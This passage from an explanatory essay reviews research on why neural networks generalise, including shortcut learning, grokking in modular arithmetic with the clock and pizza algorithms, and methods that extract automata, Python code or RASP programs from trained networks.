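Random sampling doesn't always do as well. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in some cases Guess and Check generalises worse than gradient descent. In experiments on matrix factorisation, where the model represents a table of numbers as a product of smaller tables, Guess and Check improved as the network got deeper but deteriorated as it got wider. Gradient descent generalised well throughout. So gradient descent must contribute a bias of its own, at least in some wide networks. (A penalty on large weights can add another, which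 matters for networks that first memorise and then generalise.)

One such contribution is the order in which gradient descent learns. In 2019, Kalimeris and colleagues found that almost all of a network's improvement early in training could be explained by a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted inputs. The network then learned more complex functions while keeping what the linear classifier got right. If training passes through simpler functions first and slows once it fits the data, it will tend to end near the simplest functions that fit, even if they don't have the largest volume.

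Language models show a similar progression. An $n$-gram model predicts a word from the $n-1$ words before it, using counts from a large text, so a 1-gram model uses only how common each word is. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared $n$-gram predictions with those of over 1,400 saved training stages of language models with three types of architecture and up to 12 billion weights. The language models' predictions first came to resemble word frequencies, then 2-gram predictions, and so on up to 5-grams. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones declined, especially in large models.

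Word frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context together explained much of the variation in the log-probabilities the models assigned to words. The share peaked early in training at 86% to 98%, then fell, but stayed above half even in the largest models. This is strong evidence that models learn in a consistent order, but not that each stage has the shortest description available. A 5-gram model is simple in that it uses little context, but a table of all the five-word sequences in the training text would take up far more space than a small language model.

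### When the simplest function is the wrong one

Simplicity bias helps only if the simple function that fits the training data also works on the data the network will be used on. In 2020, Shah and colleagues built a dataset where it doesn't. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, always pairing 0 with a car and 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. Standard image networks used only the digit. When the researchers swapped the digits at random, accuracy fell to about chance, even though the photograph was still enough to determine the label.

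This is *shortcut learning*, in which a network relies on a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. The Occam bound still holds, because it limits error only on new examples from the same distribution, where the digits and photographs always match. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a trivial solution to a problem that engineers have struggled with for decades is probably a shortcut. It proposes using a small network, which can learn only simple functions, to detect shortcuts in a dataset. This goes against the usual preference for simplicity, but only for hard problems.

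Larger models and more data don't necessarily remove shortcuts. Michaelov and colleagues cite evidence that as language models grow and train on more text, they keep predicting common word sequences even where those are wrong, and may do so more often.

Simplicity and generality are therefore separate properties. Which functions count as simple depends on the architecture and its starting weights, as the tanh networks showed. Whether a simple function is general also depends on which alternatives the training data rule out. Suppose the labels followed the photographs, and the digit didn't match the photograph in 5% of 10,000 training images. Recording the exceptions to the digit rule would take about 2,900 bits. A learner that minimised description length would switch to the photographs if a rule for telling cars from trucks was less than 2,900 bits longer than a rule for telling 0 from 1.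 Without any mismatches, it would keep the digit rule no matter how many images it was trained on.

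## Networks that first memorise and then generalise

In some small experiments, a network first memorises its training answers and much later switches to a solution that works on every input. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. It is the nearest thing to a controlled experiment on the hypothesis, because the solution changes while the architecture, task and training data stay the same.

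### The delay

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in the tables of operations such as division modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. When they trained a network on half of the division table, its accuracy on that half came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely rose for 100,000 steps and took almost a million to reach the same level.

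Power and colleagues trained networks on a harder task, combining permutations of five objects, using 25% to 30% of the table. Each percentage point of data they removed increased the typical time to generalise by 40% to 50%. *Weight decay*, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training. However, the million-step run did not use weight decay.

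In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 3,831 of the 12,769 possible pairs and strong weight decay. The network had memorised the training pairs after about 1,400 epochs (passes through those pairs) and generalised to the rest after about 10,000.

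### Adding by rotation

The network places numbers on a circle and adds their angles. A clock face shows the method with small numbers. Modulo 12, each hour is 30 degrees, so 4 sits at 120° and 11 at 330°. The network doesn't add these angles directly. It looks up the cosine and sine of each, then multiplies and combines them using two school identities:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
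$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

For 4 and 11, the cosines are −0.5 and 0.866 and the sines are 0.866 and −0.5. The first identity gives −0.433 + 0.433 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 correspond to 90°, or three o'clock, which is correct because 15 modulo 12 is 3. The wrap-around needs no extra step, because the two angles add up to 450°, which is the same point on the circle as 90°.

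To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate $c$, at angle $\gamma$, the score

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$

This is only a weighted sum of two numbers the network already has. In the example, 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, so the right answer scores 1 and the two next to it score 0.998, almost a tie. The network solves this by using several circles, each with a different frequency. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits $k \times a$ steps round the circle. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a higher frequency gives sharper peaks, but more of them.

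The near-ties fall on different wrong answers at different frequencies. At frequency 14, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 8 away from the right answer, because $14 \times 8 = 112$ is one step short of a full turn. At frequency 35, they are 42 away. Nanda and colleagues' network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

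### Checking the explanation

If the network works this way, only a few frequencies should matter, and removing them should destroy its performance. Nanda and colleagues found that the final weights from the hidden units to the output scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Replacing those units with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

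Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply. Removing the ten patterns from the hidden activity instead raised it to 5.27 nats, worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing uniformly. Removing every frequency except those five cut the loss by 70%. Four more networks, trained from different random starts, learned the same method but used three or four different frequencies each.

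This is strong evidence that the explanation is mechanistically faithful, since it survived interventions that could have refuted it. However, the 70% improvement in loss shows that the explanation doesn't match the network exactly, because an exact description would reproduce the network's loss rather than improve on it. The five cosines account for 95% of the variance in the output scores. Picking five of the 56 distinct frequencies takes about 22 bits, and the resulting rule answers all 12,769 pairs correctly, but reproducing the network's exact scores would take far more bits.

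Knowing the frequencies also let Nanda and colleagues track the rotation method during training. They computed a *restricted loss*, which keeps only the five frequencies in the output, and an *excluded loss*, which removes them and measures performance on the training pairs. The excluded loss rose from about epoch 1,400, so the network was already relying on the five frequencies for pairs it had memorised. The restricted loss began to fall at the same stage. Test loss stayed flat until about epoch 9,400, then dropped as weight decay removed the memorised answers. The rotation method had formed thousands of epochs before accuracy jumped, but noise from the memorised solution masked it.

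The network's method can also be easy to miss. Earlier work on multiplication modulo a prime had found a spread of all frequencies, which suggested a less readable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this came from listing the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 run 2, 4, 3, 1, so every nonzero number is a power of 2, and multiplying numbers means adding exponents. For example, $3 \times 4 = 2^3 \times 2^2 = 2^5 = 2$. With the numbers arranged by exponent, a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 turned out to use a few frequencies and the same kind of rotation. (The identities also turn up in a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained to add numbers shown as pictures.)

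### Circuit efficiency

The rotation method is short, but that doesn't establish that the network switched to it for that reason. Nanda and colleagues speculate that the complexity of memorising grows with the number of examples while that of a general method stays fixed, so the general method eventually becomes simpler. Measured in bits, a table of answers becomes longer than the 160-bit Python rule after only about 24 examples.

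Weight decay, however, penalises the sum of the squared weights, not the number of bits needed to describe them. The square root of that sum is the *weight norm*, and *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) therefore restates the argument in terms of norm. A circuit is a part of the network that computes answers in a particular way. Once a circuit gets every training answer right, training can still lower the loss by making its scores larger and so more confident, but this takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces large scores from a small weight norm, and training gradually shifts norm from inefficient circuits to efficient ones.

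On this account, grokking happens when the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. The memorising circuit has to store each new example, so its efficiency should fall as the training set grows, while the general circuit's stays the same. The two should be equal at some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues derived four predictions and tested them on addition modulo 113:

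- *Efficiency.* Networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed more norm for the same scores as the dataset grew. Networks using almost only the rotation method did not.
- *Reversal.* They took networks that had generalised perfectly and continued training on a small subset of the pairs. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. They call this *ungrokking*.
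- *Weight decay.* The subset size at which accuracy collapsed hardly changed with the strength of weight decay, which should scale the cost of both circuits alike.
- *Partial generalisation.* Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, 83% in one example.

The reversal is the most impressive result. Nobody had reported it before, and we would not expect it if the network simply found the general solution by chance and kept it. The evidence for stable mixtures is weaker, because many runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. Varma and colleagues guess that some of the six would also have done so with longer training.

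One of Nanda and colleagues' results may conflict with the third prediction. Their networks, trained on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 53, never generalised at the usual weight decay but did at five times that strength. This contradicts the theory only if the networks with weaker weight decay would have failed to generalise however long they were trained, and they may have needed more time.

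Efficiency also differs from description length, because doubling every weight in a network doubles its norm but adds almost nothing to its shortest description. Varma and colleagues put the critical size somewhat below 1,500 pairs, far more than the two dozen one would expect from the count in Python. The experiments support a preference for low-norm solutions, and in this task the short algorithm also happens to have a low norm.

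### Complexity during training

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured description length directly in transformers learning addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. At each stage of training, they rounded the weights, replaced weight matrices with simpler approximations where that helped, and compressed the result with an ordinary file compressor. They searched for the smallest file that kept the network's training loss within a fixed tolerance of the original's.

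The file grew while the network memorised and shrank as it generalised. The same rise and fall appeared at several tolerances. When networks were trained without a penalty on complexity, the file stayed large and they never generalised. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) reports similar drops in other proxies for complexity, and calls the link to compression a hypothesis about transformers, not a proof about how they train.

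Detecting the pattern requires a good compressor. Compressing the raw weights gave an almost flat line, because most of the file recorded random digits left over from the starting values and training. In some of the networks trained with weight decay, the rise and fall did not show up with rounding alone. DeMoss and colleagues' full method produced files 30 to 40 times smaller than naive compression did.

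Even so, the files were too large for the Occam bound to guarantee anything. For addition, the networks trained on about 2,550 pairs, so the file would have to be smaller than about 7,400 bits (under one kilobyte) for the bound to be useful. The evidence for the generalisation claim is therefore the timing of the fall. The tolerance also applied only to the training pairs, so a compressed file may not match the network on other pairs.

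### Delays without simplicity pressure

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) proposed the weight-norm explanation in *Omnigrok*. They produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Large starting weights can delay generalisation because the network memorises quickly and weight decay then takes a long time to shrink the weights. But the first famous example of grokking had no weight decay, so Varma and colleagues concede that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself may have a similar, weaker effect.

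In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay. It generalised late while its weight norm rose, so a falling norm can't be necessary for late generalisation.

Their explanation concerns how far the weights move. If a network's outputs are very sensitive to its weights, tiny changes are enough to fit the training data. The network then behaves like a linear model:

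$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla_w f(w_0, x)\cdot(w - w_0)$$

In *lazy* training, the gradient $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$ at the starting weights $w_0$ acts as a fixed list of features that the network can only reweight. In *rich* training, the weights move far enough to create new features. On this account, grokking occurs when a network first fits the data with its random starting features and only later learns useful ones.

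In their main example, a network learns the square of one hidden combination of $D$ inputs. A network with fixed features needs on the order of $D^2$ examples, but one that learns the right feature needs only on the order of $D$. For 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples versus 100. A network with 1,000 examples can fit them lazily, do badly on new ones, and generalise later when its weights line up with the hidden combination. Multiplying the network's output by a larger constant makes training lazier and the delay longer. A small constant removes the delay, and Kumar and colleagues report that this also works on Nanda and colleagues' transformer. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) concludes that grokking is a symptom of poor starting values.

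These results refute the claim that a falling norm always drives the switch. They are weaker evidence against the simplicity explanation, because norm and description length are different measures. In the squared-combination example, the final weights line up with a single direction, which probably makes them easier to compress than the random initial weights. The lazy-to-rich account explains when the network leaves the memorising solution, but not why the features it learns next are general.

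Some models grok, meaning they generalise long after fitting the training data, without learning new features. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found this delay in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between examples. It can happen in a linear model with more weights than training examples, because some combinations of the weights affect predictions on new examples but not on the training examples. If these combinations start out large and random, test error stays high after the model has fit the training data. Only weight decay shrinks them, by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ per step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. With $\eta = 0.001$, halving them takes about 700 steps if $\lambda = 1$ and about 7,000 if $\lambda = 0.1$.

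The model in this example never learns an algorithm, yet its test error falls late, and its description probably gets shorter as the random numbers shrink. So neither a delay nor a drop in measured complexity is enough to support the algorithm claim. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points out that a waiting time proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$ occurs both in models with fixed features and in models that learn new ones, so the delay can't be used to distinguish them.

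### Experiments on weight norm

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have tried to separate the effect of weight norm from those of the other candidates, with conflicting results. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) varied weight decay on arithmetic modulo 97, with ten runs at each strength. No run generalised at 0.001 or 0.01. Every run generalised at strengths from 0.1 to 1, and the average time to do so fell from 12,700 steps to 2,100 as weight decay increased across that range. Three runs generalised at 2, and none did at 5. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that changing the norm altered the time to grokking by a factor of about 19, compared with about two for the learning rate.

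On the other side, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) kept the norm of a network's weights fixed by repeatedly rescaling them, and the network still generalised quickly and reliably. In that study the learning rate mattered more than weight decay. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) replaced weight decay with a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights. A network learning modular addition generalised late even though the Euclidean norm of its weights was rising. Nanda and colleagues' transformers had never grokked under this kind of penalty, so the architecture or the training details must matter. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) compared runs with matched norms and found that spectral entropy, which measures how many independent directions the network's internal representation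 uses, fell before the network generalised.

Much of the conflict goes away if the norm affects speed and not the choice of solution. When weights are small, a step of a given size changes the network more, so shrinking the weights acts like raising the learning rate. Changing the norm can then slow or speed up grokking, and a network held at a fixed norm can still grok if its steps are large enough. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the two mechanisms: the network first fits the data quickly in the lazy regime, then drifts slowly towards weights that still fit the data but have a smaller norm. But this account can't fully explain runs without weight decay. In the model studied in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), the delay can persist without weight decay, and the strength of weight decay determines whether the network can reach a given test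 accuracy at all.

### Several algorithms for one task

Even for modular addition, networks learn more than one method. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the rotation method the Clock, and finds that networks similar to Nanda and colleagues' often use another method, the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between two points on the circle instead of from products of sines and cosines. On the clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 2 lies on a line through the centre at 45°. The midpoints of 0 and 3 and of 4 and 11 lie on the same line, as does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 3 modulo 12. Each possible sum has its own line, and together the lines cut the disc into slices. A network can therefore find the sum by identifying the line, without multiplying anything. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 0 and 6, because their midpoint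 is the centre, which lies on every line. The network has to use other frequencies for those cases.

Small changes to a network's width or attention strength switched it abruptly from one method to the other. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, and some used even more complicated methods. These methods can all give the same answers on all 12,769 pairs, so checking outputs can't distinguish them. The results are compatible with the hypothesis that a generalising network computes some simple algorithm. But knowing the task and the accuracy isn't enough to identify the algorithm, and a network with several flawed copies takes longer to describe than the textbook version.

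Researchers have disagreed about what the networks compute for permutations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) generalised the rotation method and proposed that networks represent the two input permutations as matrices, multiply them, and give the highest score to the candidate whose matrix matches the product. For addition modulo 113, this method reduces to the Clock, and the study reproduced Nanda and colleagues' findings on that task.

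In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Dashiell Stander and colleagues reverse-engineered networks that had learned to combine permutations of five and six objects, and came to a different conclusion. They found circuits built on cosets, which are families of related permutations. For example, all the permutations that move the first object to third place form a coset. If one permutation moves the first object to third place, and the next moves whatever is in third place to fifth, the combination moves the first object to fifth. This cuts the 120 possible answers for five objects to 24, and a few more facts of the same kind determine the answer. Power and colleagues had already seen a hint of this in one of their networks, whose output weights clustered by coset.

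The two accounts are hard to tell apart by looking for patterns in a network's activity. In the simplest matrix for a permutation, the entry in row three, column one is 1 if the permutation moves the first object to third place and 0 otherwise, so each entry records whether the permutation belongs to a particular coset. A unit that tracks membership in a coset will therefore correlate with the matrices even if the network never multiplies any. Only interventions, or formal proofs about the weights, can show which calculation the network performs.

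### The limits of small tasks

These tasks are useful because researchers know the right rule, can check every input, and can control exactly how much of the table a network sees, which has made claims about the rotation method easy to test. But the tasks are also so small that a shorter description of the network is almost guaranteed to exist, since a plain table of answers is about 80 times shorter than the list of weights in Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

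Generalising here also means only filling in missing entries in a fixed table. The network has one input symbol for each of the 113 numbers, so it can't receive a larger number. Length generalisation, which requires correct answers on inputs longer than any seen in training, therefore doesn't apply.

Networks do not always grok a short rule. Power and colleagues' networks never generalised on $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of the table, although the rule can be written in 28 characters of Python. They did learn an operation that divides when $y$ is odd and subtracts when it is even, which takes a longer program. Longer training might have changed the result. On these results, the length of a rule in Python is a poor guide to whether a network will learn it.

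Grokking needs fairly special conditions. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised without a delay, and those trained on 20% or less did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. Varma and colleagues say their explanation requires two kinds of circuit, one that memorises and one that generalises, with nothing in between. A language model has to learn spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and they expect the circuits for these to differ widely in efficiency and in how fast they form. Even if one of those circuits abruptly replaced a memorised solution, the model's overall loss might hardly change.

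## Extracting programs from trained networks

Nanda and colleagues worked out the rotation method for modular addition by hand. Other researchers have tried to automate this work, so that a computer turns a trained network's weights into a program that people can run and compare with the original network.

### Automata and Python code

A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, after each symbol. A finite automaton also updates a state at each step, but it has a fixed number of possible states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and symbol. An automaton with two states can tell whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s. Its table has four one-bit entries, and one more bit per state records the answer, so the whole automaton takes six bits.

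Weiss and colleagues (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, recover automata from networks with an algorithm called $L^*$. The algorithm checks whether the network accepts particular strings, which takes one run per string. It must also check whether the automaton built so far agrees with the network on every string and, if not, find a string on which they differ. This second check is generally intractable, as *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) explains, so Weiss and colleagues instead compare the automaton with a rougher one, which they build by dividing the network's hidden states into regions.

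When a small automaton could represent the network, the method usually took less than a couple of minutes to find one that matched the network more than 99% of the time. In one failed case, the extracted automaton had 134 states and did barely better than chance on the training set. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent that network.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method for converting trained neural networks into Python code. MIPS first searches for the smallest recurrent network that solves a task with perfect test accuracy. It then turns as many of the network's weights as possible into whole numbers without changing the function the network computes. Next, it groups the hidden states into clusters and labels each cluster with bits or whole numbers, which turns the network into lookup tables. Finally, it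 searches for short formulas that reproduce those tables.

In a network trained to add binary numbers digit by digit, the hidden states fell into four tight clusters, enough to encode two bits. There are $4! = 24$ ways to match clusters with pairs of bits, and MIPS keeps the one that gives the shortest program. The resulting program adds the way people do on paper. One bit is the output digit, which is 1 if an odd number of the two input digits and the previous carry are 1. The other bit is the new carry, which is 1 if at least two of them are. Michaud and colleagues used a program verifier to prove that this code adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof applies to the network only where its behaviour matches the code's.

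MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task on which no network reached 100% accuracy, so the 30 failures all involve networks that did well on new data. Many of the unsolved tasks have short rules, such as finding the largest number so far or keeping a running total modulo 5. In some cases the clusters were so blurred that a few table entries were wrong, so no simple formula fitted. Other networks, including those that find the most common number in a list, store information in continuous variables. These networks may still have a short description, but not as finite-state machines.

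### RASP and longer inputs

Transformers need a different language because they process all positions of the input in parallel. At each position, an attention head gives a weight to every position so far and takes the weighted average of the values stored there. Between attention steps, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the values at each position separately.

In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror these steps. `select` determines which positions each position reads from, `aggregate` averages the values at the selected positions, and element-wise operations correspond to the MLP. The program below copies a list of numbers. I have simplified the notation and left out the lines that start and end the copy. Here `q` is the position that is reading and `k` is a position it might read from.

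```
s1 = select(k == q - 1)
a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
s2 = select(a1[k] == token[q])
a2 = aggregate(s2, token)
```

The first two lines store, at each position, the number that came just before it. The last two find the position whose stored number matches the current one, and output the number at that position. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the copy has reached 23. The program finds 23 stored at the position of the 6, so it outputs 6. The program works for lists of any length, but not for lists with repeats. If 23 occurred twice, two positions would match and the program would average the numbers at those positions.

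Zhou and colleagues (2024) and Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs will also be correct on longer ones (length generalisation) if the task has a short RASP program.

The conjecture also gives one answer to which language we should use to measure a program's length, namely the versions of RASP it is stated in. Deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s takes eight characters of Python, `sum(s)%2`, and MIPS extracted a working program for this task from a recurrent network. But the task has no short program in those versions of RASP, and transformers do badly at it. The best transformer in the experiments below was right on 94% of strings of up to 50 bits but only 63% of strings of 101 to 150 bits, where guessing gives 50%.

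The conjecture connects generalisation only with the *existence* of a short program. A network could generalise on a task that a short program can solve and still compute its answers in some other way. To find out whether the network uses the short program, researchers have to recover that program from the weights.

### An exact translation that is longer than the network

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract programs from small transformers built like GPT-2, an early language model. They translate each network into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP that uses the same soft, weighted averages as real attention. They call this decompilation, after the recovery of readable source code from a compiled program.

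The translation follows separate contributions through the network. At each position, a transformer keeps a running total, which starts as the token's vector plus the position's vector. Every attention head and MLP adds its output to this total. If the operations in between are linear, a head's effect on the total is the sum of its effects on each term, and each term can become a variable in the program. People can then read the program's matrices, because they have one row for each token or position instead of one for each internal dimension of the network.

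Layer normalisation gets in the way. This operation rescales the running total before each head or MLP by dividing it by its own spread $\sigma(x)$, which depends on the input. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace the division:

$$\frac{x-\bar x}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; (x-\bar x)\,\gamma' + \beta$$

Here $\bar x$ is the average of the entries of $x$, $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\gamma'$ are fixed after training. Huang and colleagues prove that if the two sides are exactly equal, some D-RASP program gives the same output as the network on every input the network can take.

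This program behaves the same as the network, but it is enormous. A network with one layer and four heads becomes 56 lines, and one with four layers of four heads becomes 16,201,616 lines. In each layer, every head makes an averaged copy of every existing variable, which multiplies the number of variables by five, and splitting up the MLP then doubles it. Over four layers, two variables become 20,000, and each head needs a separate `select` line for every pair of variables available to it. The four-layer network has only about three million weights, so its program has about five times as many lines as it has weights.

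### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues shorten the program by intervening on the network. They give each connection between its parts a gate that can replace whatever passes through with a constant, and then train the gates and constants to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{network}\,\|\,\text{pruned network}) + \lambda \times (\text{expected number of connections kept})$$

The first term measures how far the pruned network's predictions differ from the original's. The formula resembles a two-part code, but it counts connections instead of bits. The researchers choose $\lambda$, and they try many values to get programs of different lengths. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they prune large groups of connections first and expand only what remains.

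The method then tries to replace each remaining matrix or MLP with a simple operation from a library, such as "look at the previous position" or "keep only the largest value". This worked for 34% of `select` operations, 30% of the matrices that produce outputs and 19% of MLPs. The method pushes the entries of the matrices it can't replace towards zero and whole numbers, and a person has to interpret the result from plots.

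Huang and colleagues count decompilation as successful if a program agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs of up to 150 tokens, and they keep the shortest such program. Agreement means making the same prediction at every scored position, so one differing token in a long output counts as a failure. Across the successful cases, final agreement averaged 95%. Two of the published programs fell below the threshold when library operations replaced their parts, one from 92% to 80% and the other from 94% to 86%.

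Even 95% agreement can leave an enormous residual if the errors have no pattern, because there are about $10^{45}$ strings of 150 bits.

The test also compares only outputs, so a program could pass even if some of its steps differ from the network's. The program's intermediate variables come from the network's own parts, which makes its steps more likely to match than those of a program guessed from the answers. But the method replaces MLPs that have several inputs with newly trained ones. It also tunes the leftover matrices on the task itself, checking only that agreement with the network doesn't fall too far.

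### What the programs look like

Huang and colleagues recovered the program shown earlier from a network trained to copy lists without repeats, with a library operation for every step. The program's text takes up a few thousand bits, while the weights in the network's two layers take up over three million. Networks with one and four layers, trained to find the most frequent letter in a string, gave the same three-line program. It averages all the tokens to get each letter's frequency and gives the most frequent letter the highest score.

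Another network learned which symbols may come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. Its program has four lines:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line gives every position equal weight, so `a1` holds the frequencies of opening brackets, closing brackets and a marker that appears once at the start. The second line turns these frequencies into a score for each possible next symbol, and the last two convert the scores into a yes or no for each symbol.

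The start marker lets the program recover the depth from frequencies alone. After the marker, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, their frequencies are 1/4, 2/4 and 1/4. Subtracting the closing brackets' frequency from the opening brackets' and dividing by the marker's gives 1, the current depth. The program allows an opening bracket when the depth is below four, a closing bracket when it is above zero, and the end of the string when it is zero.

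The rule about depth, though, is Huang and colleagues' interpretation of `element_wise_op`, an MLP they could not replace with a library operation. They based it on the MLP's outputs for sample inputs, and the rule does not appear in the code.

The number of lines can therefore be a misleading measure of length. The program for sorting has only five lines, but the first contains a matrix with a row and a column for each of 150 numbers, or at least 22,500 entries, and the third is an MLP. People can see that the matrix favours numbers slightly larger than the current one and that the MLP picks the strongest candidate. Replacing them with that description would make the program far shorter, but the program Huang and colleagues tested still contains the matrix and the MLP.

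### Which networks decompile

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and counted them as length-generalising if they were at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. For each task they kept the network that generalised best, and for some tasks they kept others as well.

| Tasks | Generalised | Decompiled | Did not generalise | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
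| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

A formal language here is a set of strings defined by a rule, such as all strings of correctly nested brackets. The three algorithmic tasks on which transformers did not generalise to longer inputs were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeats. Huang and colleagues conclude that transformers that do generalise to longer inputs often implement simple RASP programs, and suggest that the others rely on more entangled mechanisms.

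The successes are good evidence for the first conclusion. The contrast between the two groups is harder to interpret, because several features of the method favour networks that generalise.

One is the assumption about layer normalisation. In nearly every case, a network counted as decompilable if the assumption held well enough for the pruned version to reach 90% agreement, and as a failure otherwise. The table therefore largely shows which networks can work without dividing by $\sigma(x)$, and a network that depends on this division might still run a short algorithm. Huang and colleagues partly address this by pruning the failed networks with layer normalisation left in place. Most still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90% agreement.

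The bracket results suggest that the assumption excludes some simple algorithms. Networks for nesting depths of two, four and twelve all decompiled into variants of the same method. The network for depth three was perfectly accurate at every tested length, but it failed the layer-normalisation step. It would be odd if only depth three required a complicated mechanism.

The range of test inputs also matters. A program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so if a network copies short lists correctly but gives erratic answers on long ones, the program has to reproduce the erratic answers. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of this requirement on six networks that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens and poor beyond 100. When they required agreement only up to 50 tokens, three of the six passed the first stage of pruning. The other three still had almost no agreement once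 layer normalisation was replaced. So some networks that don't generalise to longer inputs have a sparse description on the inputs they were trained for, but the method fails on others even for those inputs.

The correspondence between generalising and being decompilable is also looser across repeated training runs. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds. On one task, two networks could be decompiled although none of the ten generalised. On another, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled.

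Huang and colleagues argue that when the method fails on a network that doesn't generalise, the failure reflects the network rather than a defect in the method. That is reasonable if such networks rely on heuristics, but it means these failures can't count against the conjecture. The five formal languages on which networks generalised but were not successfully decompiled are a better test. One of them requires the network to track whether the most recent 0 or 1 was a 0, ignoring any 2s. Theorists have proved that C-RASP, a dialect used in work on length generalisation, can't express this language, yet the network was 100% accurate on long random strings. Huang and colleagues suggest that their test strings may have been too easy, in which case the network had not fully generalised.

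Huang and colleagues do not expect a whole language model to reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training data vary too much. They think it might contain short programs for particular tasks. This is plausible because researchers have found that some attention heads in language models work like the copying program. However, Huang and colleagues did not test their method on language models.

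### Several explanations for one network

More than one program may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to list the possible explanations. One network, with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one input is 1. At least two algorithms compute this function. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

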